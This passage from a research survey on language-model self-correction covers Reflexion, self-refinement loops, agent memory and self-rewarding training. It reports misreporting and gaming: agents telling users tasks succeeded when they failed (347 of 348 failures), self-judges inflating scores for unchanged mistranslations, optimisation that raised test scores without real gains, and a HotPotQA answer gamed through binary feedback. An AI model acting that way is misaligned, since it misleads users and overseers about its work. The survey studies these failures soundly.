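| AlfWorld, 134 tasks | the environment, plus a rule for giving up | about 75 | 97 |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions (GPT-4 with search) | a reference answer | 39 | 51 |
| HumanEval, Python | tests the model wrote | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | tests the model wrote | 60.0 | 68.0 |
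| MBPP, Python | tests the model wrote | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | tests the model wrote | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems | tests the model wrote | 7.5 | 15.0 |

In AlfWorld, the environment signals only that a task is complete, so something else has to decide when to abandon an attempt. Shinn and colleagues tried both a model and a hand-written rule for this. The rule ended an attempt when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or had taken more than 30 actions. With the rule, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 trials, 22 percentage points more than the baseline. This is the paper's best-controlled result, because the baseline agent got the same resets and retries and lacked only the lessons. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials.

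HotPotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, a program checked the agent's answer against the reference answer and reported whether it was right. Shinn and colleagues report a gain of 20 points, though the appendix lists gains from 12 to 25 points depending on the model and set-up. They also tested a version that was given its previous attempt but no lesson, to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the record of the failure. Adding the lesson brought a further 8 points.

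When a question has only two possible answers, being told that one is wrong reveals the other. In an example from the appendix, the agent must say which of two musicians has been in more bands. It first picks Pete Doherty and is told that this is incorrect. On the second attempt it counts seven bands for each man, yet concludes that Jonny Craig has been in more, and passes. Few questions are this easy to game, but the example shows that HotPotQA scores can rise without better reasoning.

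For programming tasks, the agent wrote and ran up to six tests of its own, and the benchmark's hidden tests were used only for the final score. The 11-point gain on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, is measured against a single program from GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much came from the lessons rather than the extra attempts.

Reflexion didn't improve results on two tests. The small open model StarChat-beta solved 26% of HumanEval with or without lessons, which Shinn and colleagues took as a sign that useful self-correction emerges only in stronger models. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they stopped after four trials on 100 requests because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't helpful. They don't specify how the agent learned that a purchase had failed. *Retroformer* (2023), which trained the model that writes the lessons, also found only a small improvement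 on WebShop of 4 points with four retries.

### A wrong test approves a wrong program

In the earlier sensor example, a model that wrongly returns 0 for an empty list may also write a test that expects 0. If it does, Reflexion's evaluator records a success and the loop stops. The reflection step never runs, so the model writes no lesson, even if it could have written a good one.

Shinn and colleagues found that, among programs that passed all of the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval Python and 16.3% on MBPP Python, another set of short programming problems. They blame this difference for the three-point loss on MBPP.

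The false-positive rate can't be the whole explanation, because MBPP in Rust had about the same rate, 16%, and gained 4.5 points. First-try accuracy probably matters too. If 84% of approved programs are correct, approval helps a model that gets 71% right on the first try but adds little for one that already gets 80%.

The tests also produced false alarms. Of the programs that failed the agent's own tests, 59% were correct on MBPP Python, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues consider false alarms the less harmful kind of error, since the agent may notice that the test is wrong and keep its program. But the agent may also write a lesson about a bug that doesn't exist.

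An ablation on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust removed one part of the loop at a time. The base model solved 30 problems, and the agent with both tests and written lessons solved 34. Without the lessons, the agent solved 30. Without the tests, it solved 26, because it couldn't tell when a program was finished and went on to damage correct ones. Differences of four problems are weak evidence, but the result makes it hard to accept the claim in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) that the 91% on HumanEval is due to "verbal self-reflection alone".

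### Retrying with a signal

A reliable success signal improves results even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose each attempt succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that stops at its first success solves 78% of its tasks within three attempts, since 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. Without the signal, it can't tell when to stop, and its third attempt is still right only 40% of the time. Reflexion's results on AlfWorld and HotPotQA therefore don't show that a model can do well at intrinsic self-correction, where it has to judge its own answers unaided.

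It is unclear how much the lessons add to plain retrying. In the 2023 HotPotQA experiment, an agent retrying without lessons never correctly answered a question it had first got wrong. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (2025) found plain retries much more useful. Models using simple step-by-step reasoning tried again after each wrong answer, told only that the answer was wrong, and often did better than Reflexion.

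The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents six attempts at computer-control tasks, with and without lessons. Reflexion scored higher than plain retrying in four of six settings. The largest gain was on WebShop, where GPT-5.4 nano rose from 39% to 55%, but another model fell from 50% to 46%. In formal theorem proving, where a proof checker can reliably verify each attempt, *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) found no clear advantage for reflection over retrying with an instruction alone. For one of the two models tested, the estimated difference was +1.2 points, with an interval from −1.8 to +4.2. Showing the other model its own failed proof lowered its success rate by at least 10 points.

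*DecompGym* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Its agents design algorithms that break up hard optimisation problems, and 119 of 972 first attempts failed. One retry with reflection solved 94 of these, while starting afresh solved 67. After ten attempts the gap was small, with 970 problems solved with reflection and 963 without. Reflection helped most when the feedback named the defect, for example when a judge rejected a solution for claiming an optimum without proof. GPT-6 Luna mostly received feedback that its result fell short of the target, and within three attempts it solved 75 of 81 problems with reflection and 76 without. Lessons therefore seem most useful when the evaluator reports more than success or failure, and even then they mainly reduce the number of attempts needed.

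### From one task to the next

Reflexion applies its lessons to the task that produced them. Later agents also carry lessons to tasks they haven't seen. Tayal and colleagues divide these memories into raw logs of past attempts, rules distilled from them, and reusable skills. For example, ExpeL compares successes with failures to extract general rules, while Voyager collects code it can run again. ReasoningBank, a later system, distils strategies from both successful and failed attempts.

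Some systems train the lessons into the model's weights. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Reflex* that Reflexion's critique rarely contradicts a tool result that looks well-formed but is wrong, because the critique comes from the same model that failed. They instead extracted 1,170 recovery rules by comparing the successes and failures of nine models. A model then continued failed attempts with the matching rule in its prompt. They kept the continuations that passed a check, deleted the rule from the stored prompts, and fine-tuned on what remained so that the trained model would recover without seeing the rule.

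Lessons from one task can help on new ones. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran Reflexion with three recent open models on held-out tasks from AlfWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Its success rate averaged 52.9% across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 40.6% for a plain agent. On WebShop, where the original experiment had found no improvement, success rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. But a lesson reused on later tasks also has more chances to be wrong.

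### Lessons that were wrong from the start

The Reflexion paper includes an example of a wrong lesson. The question asks what role an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* played in a television comedy. On its first attempt, the agent looks up Gorden Kaye, who was not in the film, and fails. On its second, it finds the right actor, Sam Kelly. But the lesson printed with the example is to look up Gorden Kaye, which was the original mistake. Because the agent succeeded anyway, the success rate can't show that the lesson was wrong.

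Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, looked for cases where such lessons did harm. They collected 355 failures, across five memory methods, on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A model judge compared each failure with a successful run and traced 52% to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 20% of all 355 failures, the item was false. In the rest of that 52%, the agent applied a sound item where it didn't belong, misread it, or overlooked a better one.

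One of the false items again concerned a desk lamp in AlfWorld. ExpeL had stored a rule that the task ends once the lamp is on and the object is either beside it or in the agent's hand, but the agent must actually hold the object. Following the rule, the agent switched on a lamp next to a vase, declared the task finished and failed. The rule contradicts one of the runs it was drawn from, in which the lamp was on with a pencil beside it for several turns and the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

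Agents also fail by chance, so these failures have to be compared with a baseline. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had usually solved. With established memory methods, the failure rate was about the same or higher. It fell to 4.5% with a method that linked every lesson to the original run so that the agent could check it, compared with 6.5% for the same lessons without links. Lessons from failed runs, the kind Reflexion writes, were more useful than lessons from successes on the two benchmarks where Lee and colleagues tested this. But when the agent couldn't check them, lessons from failed runs also caused more failures on tasks it could already solve.

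Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. The agent acts on the lesson, the record of those actions goes into memory, and a later reflection step can derive the same error from that record. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Their evidence for the full cycle consists of associations between earlier and later lessons, so the mechanism is plausible but not established. They have clearer evidence that keeping lessons hurts performance. Agents that used each piece of guidance once and then discarded it, keeping only the raw records, did better than agents that stored the guidance in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 points.

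Repeated rewriting can also spoil lessons that began with correct information. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles that it could already solve. The model updated its stored lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles, but it still solved 100% when the lessons were written from all the solutions at once. Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved exaggerates the drop, so a replication with ten runs on 33 puzzles is more informative. In that replication, the average score fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

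### Lessons that have gone out of date

A lesson can also be correct when the agent writes it and become wrong later. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and mail services and changed one detail of how each worked. In one case, an agent had scheduled a meeting by listing people under "attendees", and the researchers then renamed that field to "guests". The agent's prompt included the new definition, but the agent wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting without participants. The agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled.

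When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, six models succeeded on 63% of tasks with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. With full documentation, agents with no experience succeeded on 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, and agents with outdated experience on 26% to 49%. At most 6% of experienced agents looked anything up before acting. In 347 of the 348 failures with full documentation, the agent reported success. The services were artificial and the changes deliberately silent, so these rates don't predict how often agents fail in practice, but they do show that past success does little to encourage an agent to check.

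The damage shrank but didn't disappear when the experience was stored in notes or skill files instead of the conversation. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) recommends tracking the versions of stored tool instructions. Recording the version in a memory file helped only a little in Xu and colleagues' experiments, narrowing the gap between valid and outdated experience from 27 to 20 points. Announcing the update raised success from 46% to 50%.

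A better success signal worked reliably. The service's reply that it had accepted the request was as misleading as a self-written test that passes a wrong program. Instructing agents to read back what the service had stored before reporting success raised the success rate from 46% to 91% with full documentation and from 23% to 69% without it. Tasks with this check took more than twice as many model calls as tasks with valid experience.

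## Why models miss and overrate their own errors

In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own answer without new information from outside, such as an agent gets by reading back what a calendar service has stored. The review can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Whether accuracy rises depends on how often each happens and on how many answers were right to begin with.

### Fixed answers and broken answers

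Suppose a share a of a model's answers is right. A round of review fixes a fraction f of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of the right ones, so the new accuracy is

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model gets a = 0.80 of its answers right, and revision fixes a fraction f = 0.10 of the wrong answers but breaks a fraction b = 0.05 of the right ones. The model keeps 0.76 and gains 0.02, so accuracy falls to 0.78. The fix rate is twice the break rate, but the model starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. To break even, f must equal b · a/(1 − a), which is 0.20 here.

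A model that starts at 0.50 with the same two rates rises to 0.525. If the rates stay constant, both models approach the same accuracy, f/(f + b), which is two thirds in this example. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that accuracy by 1 − f − b, or 0.85, so the model that started at 0.80 falls to about 0.69 after ten rounds.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same equation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict the accuracy of later rounds. Across eight models and eight datasets, the predictions closely matched the results of five real rounds. Constant rates were more plausible in their set-up because the model saw only its latest answer each time and the prompt simply asked the question again. Self-Refine's rewriting prompt contains all earlier drafts and critiques,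 so its rates could well change from round to round.

The break-even condition gets much harder to meet as models improve. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) points out that the multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a review that breaks more than 1 in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) describes the same effect as especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

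In the earlier *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both rates for 11 models. These are five of their GSM8K results, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the break-even formula.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Fix rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 20.3 |
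| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 33.8 | 4.4 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 82.4 | 82.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama 3 8B did, but it still lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to fix. Qwen2.5 72B changed almost none of its answers and gained slightly. Seven of the 11 models improved on this test, four of them by a point or less.

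These rates describe a model doing a particular task with a particular prompt. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 working programs and broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when the prompt also included material from a second model.

### Accuracy by round without outside information

The best-known evidence against intrinsic self-correction comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in the prompt. It could go through this process twice. CommonSenseQA, the second test below, uses multiple-choice questions with five options. The last column shows the results when a program compared each answer with the reference answer and stopped the loop as soon as they matched.

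| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopped by the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
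| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the reference answer, every model did worse after review. This fits Self-Refine's near-zero gain in mathematics. Most of the samples had only 200 questions, so a drop of two or three points for one model means little, but the consistent drop across models is stronger evidence.

Huang and colleagues object to the last column because anyone who already has the right answer doesn't need the model. The program also uses the reference to keep the model from revising right answers, so b = 0 and, by the equation, accuracy can't fall. As with Reflexion's retries, the gain needn't involve better reasoning. GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong. Two random guesses among the four remaining options would find the right one half the time and raise its score from 75.8%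 to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

Published accuracies don't reveal f and b separately, but Reitich shows that they limit the values f and b can take. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so it fixed at most nine and broke between eight and 17. With the reference answer, it reached 195. It couldn't break any right answers in that case, so it fixed exactly four.

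Huang and colleagues also compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. With nine responses for each method, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on GSM8K using debate and 88.2% using voting. They didn't run this comparison for a single model reviewing itself, but voting also did better in Mirzaei's later test of Self-Refine at equal token use.

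### What the review prompt gives away

Self-Refine had some of its largest gains on constrained generation, where a text must include every concept in a list. Huang and colleagues noticed that the original drafting prompt didn't clearly ask for all the concepts, while the critique prompt asked the model to find the missing ones. With these prompts, refinement raised GPT-3.5's concept coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they changed the drafting prompt to say that the text must include all the concepts, the first draft reached 81.8%, and refinement lowered coverage to 75.1%. So at least part of the earlier gain came from the critique prompt stating a requirement that the drafting prompt had left unclear.

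A review prompt can also suggest that the answer is wrong. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, give the example of a CommonSenseQA question about where one can find a snake in tall grass. The model correctly chooses "field". When prompted to find problems with this answer, it switches to "tropical forest" on the grounds that snakes also live in forests. When prompted instead to judge whether "field" is the most appropriate answer, it keeps "field".

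Liu and colleagues recommend such neutral prompts and a temperature of zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable next token. With both, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00% in one version and to 76.49% in another, or one and seven more right answers out of 1,221. This result explains much of the collapse to 38.1% in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but it hardly supports the self-correction ability claimed in Liu and colleagues' title. Huang and colleagues had also tried a prompt that only asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer, and its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%.

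A prompt that leads a model to fix more of its wrong answers usually also leads it to break more of its right ones. Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper compared three review prompts for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three datasets. Asking the question again fixed 29.3% of wrong answers and broke 9.1% of right ones. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered these rates to 14.6% and 3.8%, while one that asked for criticism raised them to 48.7% and 32.2%. Including examples in the prompt led to a similar trade-off. A critical prompt may be worth using for a model that is usually wrong, but a user rarely knows in advance which answers are wrong.

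### Higher marks for the same mistranslation

For a translation or an essay, the loop needs a score to decide whether a new version is better. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied loops in which the model scores its own outputs. They define self-bias as the average difference between the model's scores and the true scores, so a positive number means the model overrates itself. They also measured how lopsided these differences are, since a few large overestimates can cancel out many small underestimates in the average.

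Xu and colleagues had six models translate sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, then refine each translation for ten rounds. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error took off one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25. The loop accepted a new version only if the model scored it higher than the previous one. To estimate true quality, the researchers mostly compared each translation automatically with a reference translation.

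In one Yoruba example, the reference describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4 instead wrote about four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, getting the animals, their age and the course of the illness wrong.

| Version | What the translation describes | GPT-4's score | Human score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | four rats without diabetes that developed it | −11 | −11 | 0 |
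| Second | four healthy rats that developed diabetes | −10 | −12 | 2 |
| Third | four non-diabetic rats that developed diabetes | 0 | −11 | 11 |

GPT-4 changed the opening words and replaced "without diabetes" first with "healthy" and then with "non-diabetic". All the errors in meaning remained, but by the third version its judge reported no errors.

Self-bias grew over the rounds in all six models, while the quality of the translations hardly changed. To check this by hand, a graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before refinement and after ten rounds. Self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.62 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The student found no measurable improvement in quality. These figures depend on one person's ratings of a small sample, but they agree with the automatic scores. Three of the models also showed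 growing self-bias on constrained generation and mathematics.

Some of this growth would occur even if the judge had no preference for its own writing. Suppose ten versions are equally good and the judge's errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of three points. If the loop keeps the version with the highest score, the judge will have overrated that version by about 4.6 points on average. Xu and colleagues found such an effect when they had open models write several translations and keep the one they rated highest. Llama 2 7B's self-bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32. A self-rewarding loop that trains on the outputs it rates highest has the same problem.

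Selection explains part of the overrating, but models also seem to favour their own style. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations without trying to improve them. Quality fell, but all three overrated the paraphrases more, or underrated them less, than the originals. Refinement also made translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure, and a judge could easily mistake these qualities for accuracy.

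Better information about the errors helped. In another experiment, a separate model compared each translation with the reference and reported the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to correct it. GPT-4 then changed "rats" to "mice" and corrected the course of the illness in the first revision, and corrected the animals' age in the second. The human score rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. GPT-4 could evidently translate this sentence well once it knew where the errors were. Larger models were also less prone to self-bias. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, it levelled off after the fifth round, while in the two smaller versions it kept growing.

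*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies reward hacking in the same kind of loop. One model writes essays and judges them, with a different prompt for each role. The judge's score is the proxy reward, and people score the essays by the same criteria. The paper counts a significant gap between the two scores as reward hacking. By this definition, the third version of the mouse translation is an example, although no training took place.

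A score from outside the model can also rise without real improvement. In an appendix to *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly optimise code against a performance test that takes little compute. The test score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of the runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another.

### Finding the error and fixing it

Newer models still improve little when they have to find their own errors. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten requirements, and GPT-4.1 judged whether an answer met them. In self-refinement, the model could revise its answer up to four times without seeing the checklist. In guided refinement, it was told after each attempt which requirements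 it had missed. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every requirement.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

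Gemini's 31.3% was the highest score any model reached by self-refinement. The scoring is strict, so a low score doesn't mean that most of an answer was wrong. A model that met each of ten requirements 88% of the time, independently, would pass only 28% of the problems. Still, the change over five turns ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 points. A few gains in single fields were larger, such as 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 in law.

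When Lee and colleagues gave the models only half of the missed requirements, the models fixed those and largely failed to find the rest. In another test, they gave the models the full checklist before revision but didn't say which items the first answer had missed. Gemini reached 75.8%. They conclude that models can often fix an error but fail to identify what needs fixing.

This conclusion may be too strong, for the same reason that Huang and colleagues questioned the gain on constrained generation. In RefineBench, models write their first answers without seeing the checklist. Some of its requirements may concern what the examiners wanted, which nobody could discover by rereading an answer, and others may contain a fact the model didn't know. Giving the model the full checklist before its first answer would show how much of the gain comes from revision.

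Even a model that has been told its answer is wrong may be unable to fix it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation* (2026), researchers told five models whether their answers to four-option questions were correct. This raised accuracy above that of unaided reflection by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and up to 7.4 points for GPT-4o. The models differed widely in the share of wrong answers they corrected. The chance baseline for that share is one third, because a model that rules out its first answer and guesses among the other three will be right that often.

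Stronger models' errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that these models make fewer but "deeper" errors, in how they set up a problem or reason about it, while weaker models make more calculation mistakes. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of a DeepSeek model's. After three rounds of self-correction, GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors, while the DeepSeek model stopped improving after the first round, having corrected 20%.

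This is plausible, but not a general rule. Yang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, Llama 3 70B was much more accurate than the 8B version (90.7% against 71.0%) and also fixed a slightly larger share of its errors (48.1% against 44.9%).

### The same error in someone else's message

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests for this by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge it needed to correct its own reply.

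Tsui measures the gap as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, on tests ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. This is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that models miss 64.5% of their errors. Among closed models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

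Most of these errors were planted, and planted errors may be easier to recognise than real ones. Tsui therefore also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, presenting them as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been able to correct more, but the result suggests that moving an error into someone else's message helps a model catch only a small part of what it gets wrong. The model may miss the rest because of the same misunderstanding that produced them.

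Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models could already correct the error and needed only a prompt to recheck their work.

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. People who write or select example answers prefer polished ones, so the median answer in the ordinary fine-tuning sets he examined contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce corrections. In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per answer. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on only 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on mathematical tests even though over 98% of these examples came from outside mathematics, so it had probably learned a general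 habit of correcting itself.

He also compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own reply. Subtracting the difference from a model's activity made it correct more of its own errors, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. "Wait" barely changed the activity along this direction, so it must work largely in another way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of when such a word works, but it isn't convincing because the theorem states a lower limit on the word's effect and the proof derives an upper one.

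### Training a model to check itself

If training is the cause, different training should help. Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to give the right final answer to questions that came with either a right or a wrong first answer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this corrected more wrong answers and changed fewer right ones to wrong, which prompting alone could hardly achieve. SCoRe, a 2024 method, uses reinforcement learning over several turns so that the model practises revising its own attempts. S²R trains a model in two stages to verify and then correct its answers. After training with either method, the model corrects itself without outside information.

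Reasoning models have reduced this blind spot the most. They write out long solutions before answering, and the reinforcement learning behind many of them rewards correct final answers, so it can also reward noticing an error along the way. In Tsui's tests their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they did slightly better when the error was in their own text. Catching errors as they write helps explain why their first answers are so good. It also leaves fewer errors for a later review to find, and those are probably harder to catch.

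DeepSeek-R1 often rechecks its work while writing its first answer, but it doesn't always do so when reviewing that answer separately. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens in later turns, used far fewer expressions of doubt, and mostly confirmed that its existing answer was consistent. Reasoning models did somewhat better at self-refinement than comparable ordinary models, but their largest gain was 2.6 points.

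More checking can also mean more false alarms. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured how often "Wait" follows steps with and without a planted error. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after errors, and from 19.9% to 25.4% after correct steps. If one step in ten is wrong, only about 24% of the model's "Waits" follow an error, compared with 21% before training. Rechecking a correct step does no harm if the model leaves the step unchanged, but Tsui's experiment can't show how often that happens because it added "Wait" only after errors.

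### Reviews by the models of 2026

In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested 13 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a task that makes overcorrection easy to see. The models had to choose the best of several designs for a system that runs language models, using a simulator with a deliberate flaw. In half of the 58 problems, the flaw made the simulator recommend the wrong design. In the other half, it changed the predicted numbers, but the simulator still recommended the best design. A model that always followed the simulator would get half the problems right.

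After choosing, each model reviewed its decision and named any flaw that mattered. Each model attempted every problem three times, making 174 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong ones, a gain of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong ones, a gain of about one point. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did best overall and gained mainly by accepting sound recommendations they had first rejected.

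About a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the flaw still chose the wrong design, and even the two best models sometimes rejected a sound recommendation because of a harmless flaw. When Hwang and colleagues told three models to inspect the relevant code before choosing, two found the flaw much more often, but their choices didn't consistently improve.

The gains from review are larger than most in RefineBench, but they don't come only from reconsidering an answer. During the review, the models could open files they had skipped earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed code in only 4% of its first turns, but at some point in 80% of its conversations. The review prompt also directed attention to the simulator's flaws, which the first prompt hadn't mentioned. Hwang and colleagues didn't compare the review with a fresh attempt given the same instructions and compute, so it is unclear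 whether rereading the first choice helped.

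## Training a model on scores it gives itself

A model's scores for its own answers can serve as rewards in training, after which the updated model writes and scores the next batch. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) trains a model this way. The quality of a fixed reward model limits what the policy can learn. Yuan and colleagues hoped to lift that limit by having one model both write and judge answers, so that improvement at one task would carry over to the other.

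### From seed data to preference pairs

The researchers started from Llama 2 70B, an open model that had not been fine-tuned, and trained it on two sets of seed examples. The first contained 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people also ranked the answers. The second contained 1,630 examples of judging, each with a prompt, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. A fine-tuned version of the model wrote these justifications and scores, and the researchers kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. Training on both sets produced a model called M₁.

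Each later round goes as follows:

1. A language model writes new prompts, with eight existing ones as examples.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and a program averages the three scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages form a preference pair, unless the two averages are equal.
5. DPO trains the current model on these pairs, and the next round starts from the result.

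If the four answers have average scores of 3.67, 4.33, 4.00 and 3.33, training makes the second answer more likely relative to the fourth and does not use the other two. M₁ labelled 3,964 pairs this way to train M₂, and M₂ labelled 6,942 pairs to train M₃.

The scoring prompt adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before training on any judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs using this prompt, but on only 26.6% using a prompt that described five grades of quality.

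### What two rounds changed

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. The table also shows MT-Bench scores, which GPT-4 assigns out of ten.

| Measure | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings (% of pairs) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
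| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other categories | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K (% solved) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is ordinary fine-tuning on the seed data. The loop ran twice, and the win rate roughly doubled. In a small blind test on 50 prompts, which the researchers judged themselves, later models also did better against a baseline trained only on the human-written answers.

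M₃'s answers were 2.3 times as long as M₁'s. Model judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the gain in win rate may reflect length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't know whether reward hacking can occur in their set-up.

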